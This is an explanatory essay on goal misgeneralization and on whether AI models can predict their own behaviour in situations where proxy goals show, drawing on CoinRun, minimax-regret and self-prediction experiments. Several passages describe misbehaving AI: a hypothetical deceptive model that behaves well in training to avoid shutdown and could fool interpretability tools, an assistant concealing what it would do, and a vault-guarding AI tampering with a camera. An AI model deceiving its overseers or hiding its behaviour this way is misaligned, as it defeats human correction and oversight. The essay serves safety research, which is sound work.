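# Whether AI models can still predict their own behaviour in the situations where misgeneralized goals appear

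## Proxy goals, distribution shift and the idea of asking a model what it would do

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. During training, the developers reward behaviour that serves the intended goal, but nearly the same behaviour also serves a different goal, called the proxy goal, so the training results don't show which one the model has learned. The difference appears after a distribution shift, when the model meets situations that differ from those in training.

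Developers would like to find a proxy goal before it causes harm. One proposal is to describe a new situation to the model and ask what it would do. This works only if the model's predictions stay accurate in the situations where the proxy goal becomes apparent, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

A model can also fail in a new setting because it can no longer function there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this loss of competence with goal misgeneralization in a single agent (a model that acts in an environment). The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world, largely by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck and doing nothing coherent. Goal misgeneralization appeared when they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres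 in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though its past rewards were among its inputs, and it scored far worse than it would have by acting at random.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from the problem of a badly written reward. If developers reward the wrong thing, a model that does the wrong thing scores well, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly in the new situation on the same reward it was trained with. Shah and colleagues explain that a bad reward gives incorrect feedback, while in goal misgeneralization the feedback was correct but consistent with several goals. The two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store despite training to be harmless. It may have learned "be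 informative" from innocuous questions, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters may have rewarded that sort of answer, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach one coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward.

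In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested which goal agents had learned. They trained the agents on 100,000 generated levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which required the same moves as getting the coin in every training level.

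The work first appeared in 2021, under the name "objective robustness failure". People had discussed goal misgeneralization informally since at least 2016, but this work first made it something researchers could produce and measure.

The size of the effect is easy to misjudge, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that cycles through three rightward moves. They think the gap of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent being better at staying alive. When they watched the agent play, it ran past the coin and then jumped up and down against the far wall.

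In a cleaner control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to the same trained agent, and its rewards hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline, but their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that baseline, so some coin-seeking may have survived in them. The three groups trained and scored their agents differently, so a small disagreement like this is not surprising. All three found agents that mostly behave as if the coin were not there.

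When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and it fell further as they randomized more levels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. So the problem is easy to fix if somebody knows which feature of the training levels to vary.

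### Distinguishing situations, and how rare they can be

A level with a moved coin is a distinguishing situation because pursuing the intended goal there requires different behaviour from pursuing the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a margin C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because its purpose is to identify whether training in a level ever penalizes pursuit of the proxy.

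They then describe the move from training to deployment with two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and beta (β) is their share in deployment. A proxy-distinguishing shift is any shift where β is larger than α. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1, so distinguishing levels are very rare in training but make up nearly all of deployment. The original CoinRun experiment had α = 0.

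Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an α above zero, which gives the model some correction, may still not be enough. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best score. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the proxy can therefore be acceptable in training and still fall short by more than β times C in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a loss of at most 0.01 in training can become a loss of more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy is among the acceptable ones. Whether training produces it depends on which solutions the model and the training method favour, which the theorem doesn't cover.

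Their experiments in small maze games with a mouse give rough estimates of the threshold. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mix. The figure was about the same in a game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% from CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every environment, and nobody has a figure for a large model in a messy domain.

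They study a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In most of their tests it beat the fixed mix. But an adversary can only multiply distinguishing levels that it finds or can build. The hard part is finding distinguishing situations, and developers of general-purpose models face this difficulty on a larger scale. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training (there is no major world war, for instance) and that a learned goal may depend on any of them.

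### Predicting behaviour instead of stating goals

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by the possibility of asking a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings. Its experiments tested something narrower and easier to check.

The researchers put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked a model to predict a property of its answer, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They then gave the model the prompt itself, in a separate conversation with random variation switched off, and compared its actual behaviour with this self-prediction. They asked for a property because a model told to give its whole output could ignore the hypothetical wording and just respond to the prompt.

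The CoinRun agent cannot answer questions, but Shah and colleagues also report a case in a language model. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with letters in them. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values before giving the result. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as though its goal were to ask at least one question first.

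One could try to find this out by asking the model to predict its own behaviour: given the expression 6 + 2, would your first reply be a question or a number? If the model answers "a question", it reveals the proxy goal. If it answers "a number", a single run shows that it was wrong. One could instead ask the model for its goal in the task. It might well reply that the goal is to evaluate the expression after asking for any values it needs. That answer fits all ten examples, and no single run can show whether it is right.

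The main advantage of a prediction over a stated goal is that it can be scored. It also requires less of the model. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to reach it. A model without such a representation has no goal to report, however honest it is, but it might still be able to say what it would do next.

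The CoinRun agent has two parts, one that picks moves and one that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. That suggests a goal of reaching the wall. When they made the wall passable, however, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests a goal of moving right. It is hard to say which of these is the agent's goal, and perhaps that question has no good answer, but there is a definite answer to what the agent does at a wall it can pass through.

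An investigator who asks a model about its behaviour can still infer its goal from the answers. Langosco and colleagues describe how, in principle, to infer a goal from behaviour. The investigator assigns a prior probability to each candidate goal, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that goal, and ranks the results. They warn that this computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, but people do an informal version of it whenever they try to work out what someone wants. Reliable self-predictions could replace observed behaviour in that inference. Describing a thousand situations to a model also takes far less work than building them, and some situations, such as the outbreak of a pandemic, cannot be staged.

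Asking a model what it would do has two problems. First, the questioner still has to think of the right situation, and few people would ask about passable walls unless they already suspected something. Second, and more seriously, asking would help most in cases where nobody has compared the model's prediction with its behaviour. The questioner then has to trust the answer because the model scored well elsewhere, but Binder and colleagues report no success on more complex tasks or on those that required generalization beyond the training distribution.

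### Not knowing and not telling

A wrong self-prediction can have two different causes. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice used to meet her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned the goal of booking restaurants instead of the intended goal of booking whatever Alice prefers. Someone could have asked it in 2019 what it would arrange if a dangerous infection were going around.

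The assistant might have answered "a video call" out of ignorance, because that is what a sensible assistant would arrange and it had no representation that it would book a table instead. It might also have given that answer while representing, somewhere in its computation, that it would book the table and that Alice would object, which would be concealment. Or it might have answered "a restaurant" without recognizing that anything was wrong, and the answer would still have revealed the problem. A model can report its behaviour correctly without recognizing its goal as a mistake.

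Scoring a model's answer against its behaviour does not show whether an error comes from ignorance or concealment, because both can produce the same wrong answer, but the two need different remedies. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive model that pursues an undesired goal and behaves well in training because it "knows" that its developers may otherwise shut it down. Investigators might find that knowledge using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computation, or a second model that shares the first one's weights and has the job of exposing its faults. Shah and colleagues add that a deceptive model might learn to fool the interpretability tools. With an ignorant model, these methods cannot find information about what it would do because the model does not contain it, and rewarding honesty will not produce it.

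What follows is mainly about models' ignorance of what they would do. This ignorance requires no hostile intent or awareness of being under scrutiny, so it could affect quite ordinary models. It also comes first because a model has to be able to predict what it would do before it can hide it.

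## The argument that self-prediction fails where proxy goals show

Proxy goals tend to show in situations that test designers didn't think to include. A model that can't predict what it would do in those situations can therefore still score well on tests of self-prediction, which makes the failure hard to notice. The argument below splits this concern into premises that can be checked separately.

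### Two ways for a question to be new

The phrase "outside the training distribution" is ambiguous here. It can mean outside the situations in which the model learned to act, or outside the questions on which developers trained or checked its self-predictions.

Developers train a hypothetical flight-booking assistant on holiday bookings. They then pick 300 of those bookings, ask the assistant which flight it would book in each, and compare its answers with what it does. If they ask about one more holiday booking, the situation resembles its training and they have already checked answers of this kind. If they ask how heavily the assistant weighs price against arrival time, the situations are still familiar, but nobody has checked an answer of this kind. If testers instead write some business bookings, ask for predictions, and run the assistant on them, the situations lie outside its training,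 but the testers know how accurate its predictions were.

A self-prediction would help most when both the question and the kind of choice are new to the model, as with a business booking that nobody has run. Experiments often change only one of the two. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for fictitious characters and then asked them to state the preferences behind those choices. They had never trained the models on that question, but the choices were of the same kind as in training.

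### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. In the checked cases, the intended goal and the proxy goal mostly recommend the same behaviour.
2. Several predictors therefore fit those cases. One of them describes what the intended goal recommends, and another tracks what the model does.
3. Checking does not favour the predictor that tracks what the model does.
4. So accuracy in the checked cases gives no assurance about distinguishing situations.

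A "predictor" here is whatever process inside the model produces its self-predictions. An idealizing predictor describes the intended goal, while a tracking predictor follows the model's real behaviour.

The conclusion is only that developers can't tell from a good score on the checked cases whether a model has the tracking predictor. A model might have it, in which case its answers in distinguishing situations would be mostly right.

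### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, developers want a flight assistant to book whichever flight best meets the traveller's needs. They train it on bookings for holidaymakers, who nearly always want the cheapest flight, so it learns the proxy goal of booking the cheapest one. The developers then sell the assistant to companies, whose staff often have to land before a meeting.

Suppose the share of distinguishing situations is α = 0.01 before the shift and β = 0.9 after it, and the checks come from the same holiday bookings as the training. The idealizing predictor predicts that the assistant will choose the flight that suits the traveller, so it is right in every ordinary booking and wrong in every distinguishing one. The tracking predictor reflects the assistant's real habit but misreads the fares one time in ten, equally often in both kinds of booking.

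| | Holiday bookings (α = 0.01) | Company bookings (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Idealizing predictor | 99% | 10% |
| Tracking predictor | 90% | 90% |

The ranking reverses under fairly general conditions. The idealizing predictor scores 1 − s, where s is the share of distinguishing situations, and the tracking predictor scores 1 − e, where e is its error rate. The idealizing predictor therefore scores higher when s is smaller than e. If e = 0.1, the order flips between any share α below 0.1 and any share β above it.

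Checking 30,000 cases of the same kind instead of 300 would only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking. With 300 cases, the idealizing predictor already gets about 297 right and the tracking predictor about 270, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

About three of the 300 cases distinguish the goals, and roughly one in twenty samples of this size would contain none (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). In this simplified example, the idealizing predictor gets only those three wrong, so anyone who looked at its errors would find the proxy goal. A real predictor would also make ordinary mistakes. If it got 5% of the ordinary bookings wrong too, the three errors that reveal the proxy goal would be mixed with about fifteen others, and its score of 94% would still be higher than the tracking predictor's.

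Yet three cases are plenty of evidence to tell the two predictors apart if you know which three they are. The idealizing predictor would always get all three wrong, while the tracking predictor would do so only one time in a thousand.

### Good calibration on average, none where it matters

The problem also stays hidden if developers ask the assistant for a probability with each prediction and check its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the idealizing predictor attaches 99% to every answer. It is right in 297 of 300 cases, or 99%, so its calibration is perfect overall even though it is wrong in all three distinguishing cases.

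The usual way to check confidence more closely is to group predictions by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its success rate. Here all the predictions fall into one group, which appears perfectly calibrated. After the move to company bookings, the assistant still states 99% confidence but is right 10% of the time. A drop in confidence in unusual cases would help, but a request to land by noon is an easy case for the idealizing predictor because the intended goal gives a clear answer.

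If a fraction α of cases are distinguishing ones, average accuracy is (1 − α) times the accuracy in ordinary cases plus α times the accuracy in distinguishing cases. With α = 0.01, accuracy in the distinguishing cases can fall from 100% to zero and lower the average by only one percentage point.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that testing a model on held-out data (data set aside from training) supports claims only about its aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. One remedy they review is stratified evaluation, in which testers split the test data by some feature and score each part separately. Work on fairness, for example, has split images of people by skin type. Splitting the 300 bookings by whether the cheapest flight suits the traveller would expose the idealizing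 predictor, but testers can only split the data by a feature they have thought of.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

The argument closely resembles one in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions make the video look good by tampering with the camera, so the developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer.

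This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates what the AI has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. If the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in all of those cases, and Christiano and colleagues don't think it is obvious which one training would produce. Their answers differ when a thief fakes the video too well for anyone to notice.

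The idealizing predictor corresponds to the human simulator, because both give the answer people would expect without basing it on the thing being asked about.

Self-prediction is easier than the vault problem in one way, because the correct label is the model's actual behaviour. If developers run a case where the idealizing predictor and an accurate one disagree, the result counts against the idealizing predictor. In the vault story, people write the labels, and whenever they make a mistake, training rewards the human simulator for copying it.

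In another way, the flight assistant's case is harder than the vault story, because the assistant may have no information about its habit for a direct translator to report. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of their method only if the model has the information to answer correctly. The AI in the vault story does, because it could not have predicted the faked video without representing the tampering somewhere.

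### How well the premises hold up

Whether the two goals mostly agree in the checked cases depends on where the checks come from. If developers draw them from the training distribution, distinguishing cases should be scarce, but they can still make up more than 1% of the checks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a threshold of about 10% in two of their maze games. At that rate, 300 checks would include about 30 distinguishing cases, and the idealizing predictor would score 90%, no better than the tracking predictor in the example. The premise is safest when distinguishing cases are very rare, and developers can make it false by drawing checks from outside the training distribution.

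The claim that several predictors fit the same cases has good support outside self-prediction. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They examined procedures used in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, and varied only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that did not affect this performance. The resulting models behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs, so the data had not determined which of them training would return. If the models had all got worse together, that would have suggested a common flaw inherited from the data.

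None of those models was predicting its own behaviour. For language models, there is at least some evidence that self-predictions may not depend on tracking their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. The models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves. A description of AI agents in general differs somewhat from a description of the intended goal, but a model can give either without tracking what it does.

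Checking does slightly favour the tracking predictor, contrary to the premise, if the two predictors are equally accurate in ordinary cases. The advantage is at most α, which is one percentage point in the flight example, or three cases in 300. It disappears if the idealizing predictor is more accurate in ordinary cases by slightly more than that. This may well be so, because a language model has read a great deal about how a helpful assistant behaves and much less about its own habits.

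Training on self-predictions could widen that edge. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to report facts about their internal state, such as which of several specialized subnetworks a layer ranked highest for a given word. Each training step changes the model, so a label collected earlier may describe a state the model is no longer in. Training on outdated labels penalizes a model for reading its present state correctly and rewards it for reconstructing the answer from the input. Geiping argues this as a reason to collect fresh labels throughout training, but does not measure the effect. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so such labels can go out of date in practice.

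Training might still favour the right predictor if it selected on something besides the score. Christiano and colleagues considered several options for the vault. One is to penalize complexity, which could favour a direct translator because it only needs to know how the AI represents each human concept, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. They object that the translator, unlike the human simulator, has to grow as the AI's picture of the world becomes more complicated. The same worry applies to the flight assistant, because a description of a good travel agent stays short however complicated the assistant's real habits are.

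They are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, since a direct translator can reuse inferences that the AI has already made. A model predicting its own behaviour has fewer inferences to reuse because it has not yet acted in the situation. It would need self-simulation, running the process that would produce the behaviour and reading off the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that models predict themselves better than other models do, along with the rival explanation that each model just resembles itself most.

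Accuracy in familiar cases sometimes predicts accuracy in unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with a misleading colour cue, then tested them on digits where the cue was weaker. When few of the training labels were wrong, classifiers that did better before the shift also did better after it. With enough wrong labels the relation reversed, although it stayed positive if training stopped before the classifiers had fitted every wrong label. The study did not test self-prediction, but it shows that higher accuracy before a shift can go with either higher or lower accuracy after it, depending on the quality of the labels. In self-prediction, outdated records of a model's behaviour would be one source of bad labels.

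In another experiment, Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a linear probe, a simple readout of a model's internal activity, only on prompts without the word. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces the experiment and reports that such a probe can recover the correct answer even when "Bob" is present. This is a success for eliciting latent knowledge, because the readout carried over from the easy cases to the hard ones, but it would fail as self-prediction. A predictor that kept giving the correct answer would be the idealizing predictor, because the model answers those prompts incorrectly.

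### Prediction and action share the same weights

A natural objection is that the same network produces a model's behaviour and its self-predictions. If training teaches the assistant to book the cheapest flight, the same change in its weights may also teach it to predict that it will do so.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 randomly generated labels. The model also learned to name the right labels when asked what its first or second word was likely to be, though the researchers had never trained it on that question. They had restricted its output to the 50 labels. It may simply have linked each prompt with a label and produced that label whatever the question was, but its predictions still changed when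 its behaviour changed.

Shared weights do not guarantee accurate reports, though. In the vault story, the reporter has access to everything the AI computes about what is going on, but it can still be a human simulator because it can ignore most of that information. Atkinson and colleagues found a similar gap between choices and reports in real models. They gave each of 100 characters hidden preferences over five attributes (one character was Gregor Samsa, choosing a washing machine by noise, price and so on) and trained Qwen3-32B to choose as each character would. At an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the preferences it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those its choices revealed. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training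 never rewarded reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices was somewhat negative.

The difference seems to depend on where in the network a model stores what it has learned. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and estimated which layers mattered for each task. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The overlap score for the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate group and 0.08 in the other. In a separate experiment, a smaller model's reports became markedly more accurate when the researchers restricted its learning to the first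 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

This supports a narrower version of the objection. Predictions may track behaviour when both use the same internal representations, and researchers can partly measure whether they do. But the overlap scores can distinguish groups of models without reliably classifying a single model, and the models were tested only on the kinds of choices they had trained on. A model could use shared representations for familiar choices and something else for unfamiliar ones.

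The answers can also depend on the model's internal state without describing it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers change when that state changes. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

Even when a model uses the same representations to predict its behaviour and to act, a written question may not activate them. The flight assistant's habit of choosing the cheapest flight might depend on seeing the column of fares in its search results. If a developer asks what it would book for a traveller who must land by noon, when the cheapest flight lands at three, the question contains no such column. The habit may then not affect the answer, and the assistant would say that it would book a flight that lands by noon.

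The evidence for this reply is indirect. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they showed the models the exact test questions. This would be expected if the original wording triggers habits that a summary does not. But the exact questions contain more information, and they also improved predictions about AI agents in general. A proper test would keep the information the same and vary only whether the question contains the feature that drives the proxy goal. Neither this experiment nor the one with fictitious characters does that.

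### Adding distinguishing cases to the checks

Developers could also add cases that distinguish the goals, and a few would be enough in the flight example. Once these cases make up more than 10% of the checks, the tracking predictor has the higher average score. If developers score them separately, three are enough. But to choose these cases, developers must already have some suspicion of the proxy goal, as with the passable wall in CoinRun. Developers without that suspicion may add bookings with pets, night flights and lost passports, and learn nothing about how the assistant treats price.

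This reply isn't decisive, because some methods look for distinguishing cases without a named proxy. The adversary in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes had no information about the proxy goal. When it was allowed to edit levels in ways that could make them distinguishing, it could prevent misgeneralization even if the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels. This method relies on a reward that still measures the intended goal correctly in unusual levels. Maze designers have such a reward, but a company training a general-purpose assistant often doesn't.

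*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers could check the situations where these models disagree for ones that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal, though there is no guarantee that any of the models has learned the proxy goal developers are worried about.

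Testers can also make the checks unlike the earlier ones. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a test of this kind for developers' forecasts. The developers see the results of a first set of evaluations and then predict the results of a second set, which can be more varied and which they are not allowed to run beforehand. Testers could apply the same procedure to a model's self-predictions. Chan adds that the direction of an error may matter, because overestimating a model's safety can do more harm than underestimating it. The idealizing predictor's errors on distinguishing cases all overestimate safety, since each one describes the intended behaviour where the model does something else. A tester who counted such errors separately would have a better chance of noticing the three bookings among the eighteen mistakes.

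Developers don't need a self-prediction for a distinguishing case they have already run, so the added checks are useful mainly if they improve predictions, or give reason to trust them, in cases that nobody runs. Christiano and colleagues found a problem with a similar plan. They considered adding cases to the reporter's training data in which one person deliberately fools another and then supplies the true label. A simple human simulator fails on those cases, but a more thorough one, which checks for every trick that a person could think of, passes them all and still misses tricks that only the AI understands.

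The same could happen with the flight assistant. After a dozen added cases about early meetings, one predictor that fits all the cases is "the flight that suits the traveller, except that price comes first". It would predict the new company bookings correctly. But if the assistant had also learned to prefer the airline listed first in the search results, because that airline was usually the best choice in training, the new predictor would miss this preference, just as the old one missed the preference for cheap flights.

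## Whether models simulate themselves, and how far trained self-prediction transfers

How accurate a model's self-predictions are in new situations depends on how it produces them. A model that relies on a memorised description of itself can predict only what the description covers, while one that runs its own decision process on the new situation and reports the result could predict habits that nobody has described, including habits that come from a proxy goal.

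### How self-simulation would work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing the text so far through its layers once for each token. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could fit a small simulation of itself into a single pass. Suppose someone asks a model for the second letter of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount". Some layers process the quoted prompt much as they would if it stood alone and arrive at "Fuji", the word the model would have written. Later layers extract the second letter, and the model writes "u" without first writing "Fuji".

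The flight assistant could do something similar. A developer gives it a list of flights for a traveller who must land by noon and asks whether the flight it would book lands in time. In a self-simulation, the process that normally picks a flight runs on the list and picks the cheapest one, which lands at 3 p.m. The assistant then compares that time with noon and answers "no". It doesn't need to know that it prefers cheap flights, because that preference already affects which flight the process picks.

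An assistant that had memorised "I book the flight that suits the traveller" would answer "yes". One that had memorised "I book the cheapest flight" would get this case right, but that sentence leaves out other habits, such as preferring the first airline on the list, and would go out of date if further training changed how the assistant books. A self-simulation would reflect those habits and changes because it uses the assistant's current weights.

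If models do simulate themselves, their predictions should change when further training changes their behaviour, and should get worse when the behaviour is too long to simulate in one pass. Other models should predict their behaviour less accurately, since they can't run the same process. Binder and colleagues tested each of these consequences, but did not look for a simulation inside the models.

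### Training models to predict themselves

The researchers fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, on about 30,000 hypothetical questions each. The correct answer to each question was a property of the model's actual reply. The prompts came from six datasets, which required the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia, continue lists of countries or colours, answer science questions, or choose between more and less wealth-seeking or power-seeking options. The researchers then tested the models on six other datasets, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, exam questions and choices about self-preservation.

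GPT-4o's average accuracy on these held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because models without the training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as an error.

Accuracy of 49.4% is also hard to interpret alone, since some questions have two possible answers and others have many. The paper therefore compares each model with a simple rule that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. Before training, the models did about as well as this rule. Afterwards, GPT-4o beat it for some properties of its reply but not for others, such as the third word.

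Cross-prediction, in which one model predicts another's behaviour, gives a better idea of where the accuracy comes from. The researchers trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama 70B's behaviour. If the examples contained everything needed to predict Llama 70B, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it was the more capable model. But Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with only 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama 70B predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

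More data did not close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. One possible flaw is that the cross-prediction questions still asked what "you" would do, although the correct answers came from another model. The researchers expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome any confusion from this wording, and early experiments supported that expectation.

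The calibration result is harder to explain as memorisation. In training, the models saw only the property of their most likely reply, not how likely that reply was or what the alternatives were. To test calibration, the researchers sampled 20 ordinary replies and 20 predictions for each prompt. If a model replies "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time.

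Self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama 70B's predicted and measured probabilities for the second letters of animal names from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. Self-trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers, which would make sense if they simulated a range of possible replies.

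The remaining experiment changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o further on 1,000 replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This training contained no hypothetical questions, but it also changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts. On prompts where its replies had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

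A model that had memorised its earlier behaviour should have predicted its old replies better than its new ones. The result therefore suggests some link between the process that produces behaviour and the one that predicts it. The link is loose, since at least about 43% of predictions matched neither the old behaviour nor the new.

When the researchers used more examples to change a model's behaviour, the model lost its ability to predict itself. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would reduce this effect, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. A developer who teaches a model to predict itself and then keeps training it for other purposes could therefore change its behaviour and damage its self-predictions at the same time.

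### New prompts, familiar questions

These results show some transfer, but the test differed only modestly from the training. Models trained to predict the second letter of a country's name were tested on predicting the second letter of an animal's name. The self-prediction training hadn't included the animal lists, but continuing a list was already a familiar task for GPT-4o.

The experiments also did not separate an intended goal from a proxy goal. Most of the questions had no intended answer, because nobody trains a model to prefer replies with a particular second letter, so an idealizing predictor would have no basis for answering them. The tests therefore show that a tracking predictor can develop where no idealized description competes with it, which is an easier case than the flight assistant's.

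The questions about wealth-seeking and self-preservation are closer to the difficult case, since training data contains a great deal about how a good assistant should choose. For Llama 70B, self-prediction training gave a clear calibration advantage over cross-prediction training on first words and second letters, but not on these ethical choices. GPT-4o showed the advantage across the properties tested, including the ethical ones. One model's failure is weak evidence, especially because a question with two options leaves less room for any advantage. It would still be worth checking whether self-knowledge is weakest where the model has a ready-made description of good behaviour.

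The experiment with Claude's replies comes closest to the conditions for finding a proxy goal. Training on those replies changed GPT-4o's behaviour, even on prompts outside the training set, and its predictions about itself partly shifted to match without being trained to. But the training produced a mixture of small changes that didn't reflect a single goal, and the test prompts resembled the training prompts. A better test would train a proxy goal into the model, then ask for predictions only in situations where that goal and the intended one would lead to different behaviour.

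### Long replies, pressure and other kinds of self-knowledge

The models failed when the property depended on a long reply. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether their review of a film would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how many words they would write. This fits self-simulation, because a model can't work through a hundred words in the one pass it has for its answer. A person who knows they dislike violent films can predict that they would review one badly without writing the review first. The failures also show that the models did not make up for the single-pass limit with this kind of general description of themselves.

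This limits what self-simulation could reveal about goals. A preference for cheap flights shows up in a single choice, but many proxy goals would affect a model's behaviour only over a long series of actions. To predict those effects, the model would have to simulate its replies, the results of its actions and its responses to those results.

The test of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, had a different kind of negative result. The task was to predict whether a model would change its answer if a user followed up with "Are you sure?". Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o reached 76.5% when trained on the same examples to predict Llama 70B. Apparently the examples contained enough information to predict when Llama 70B changes its answer.

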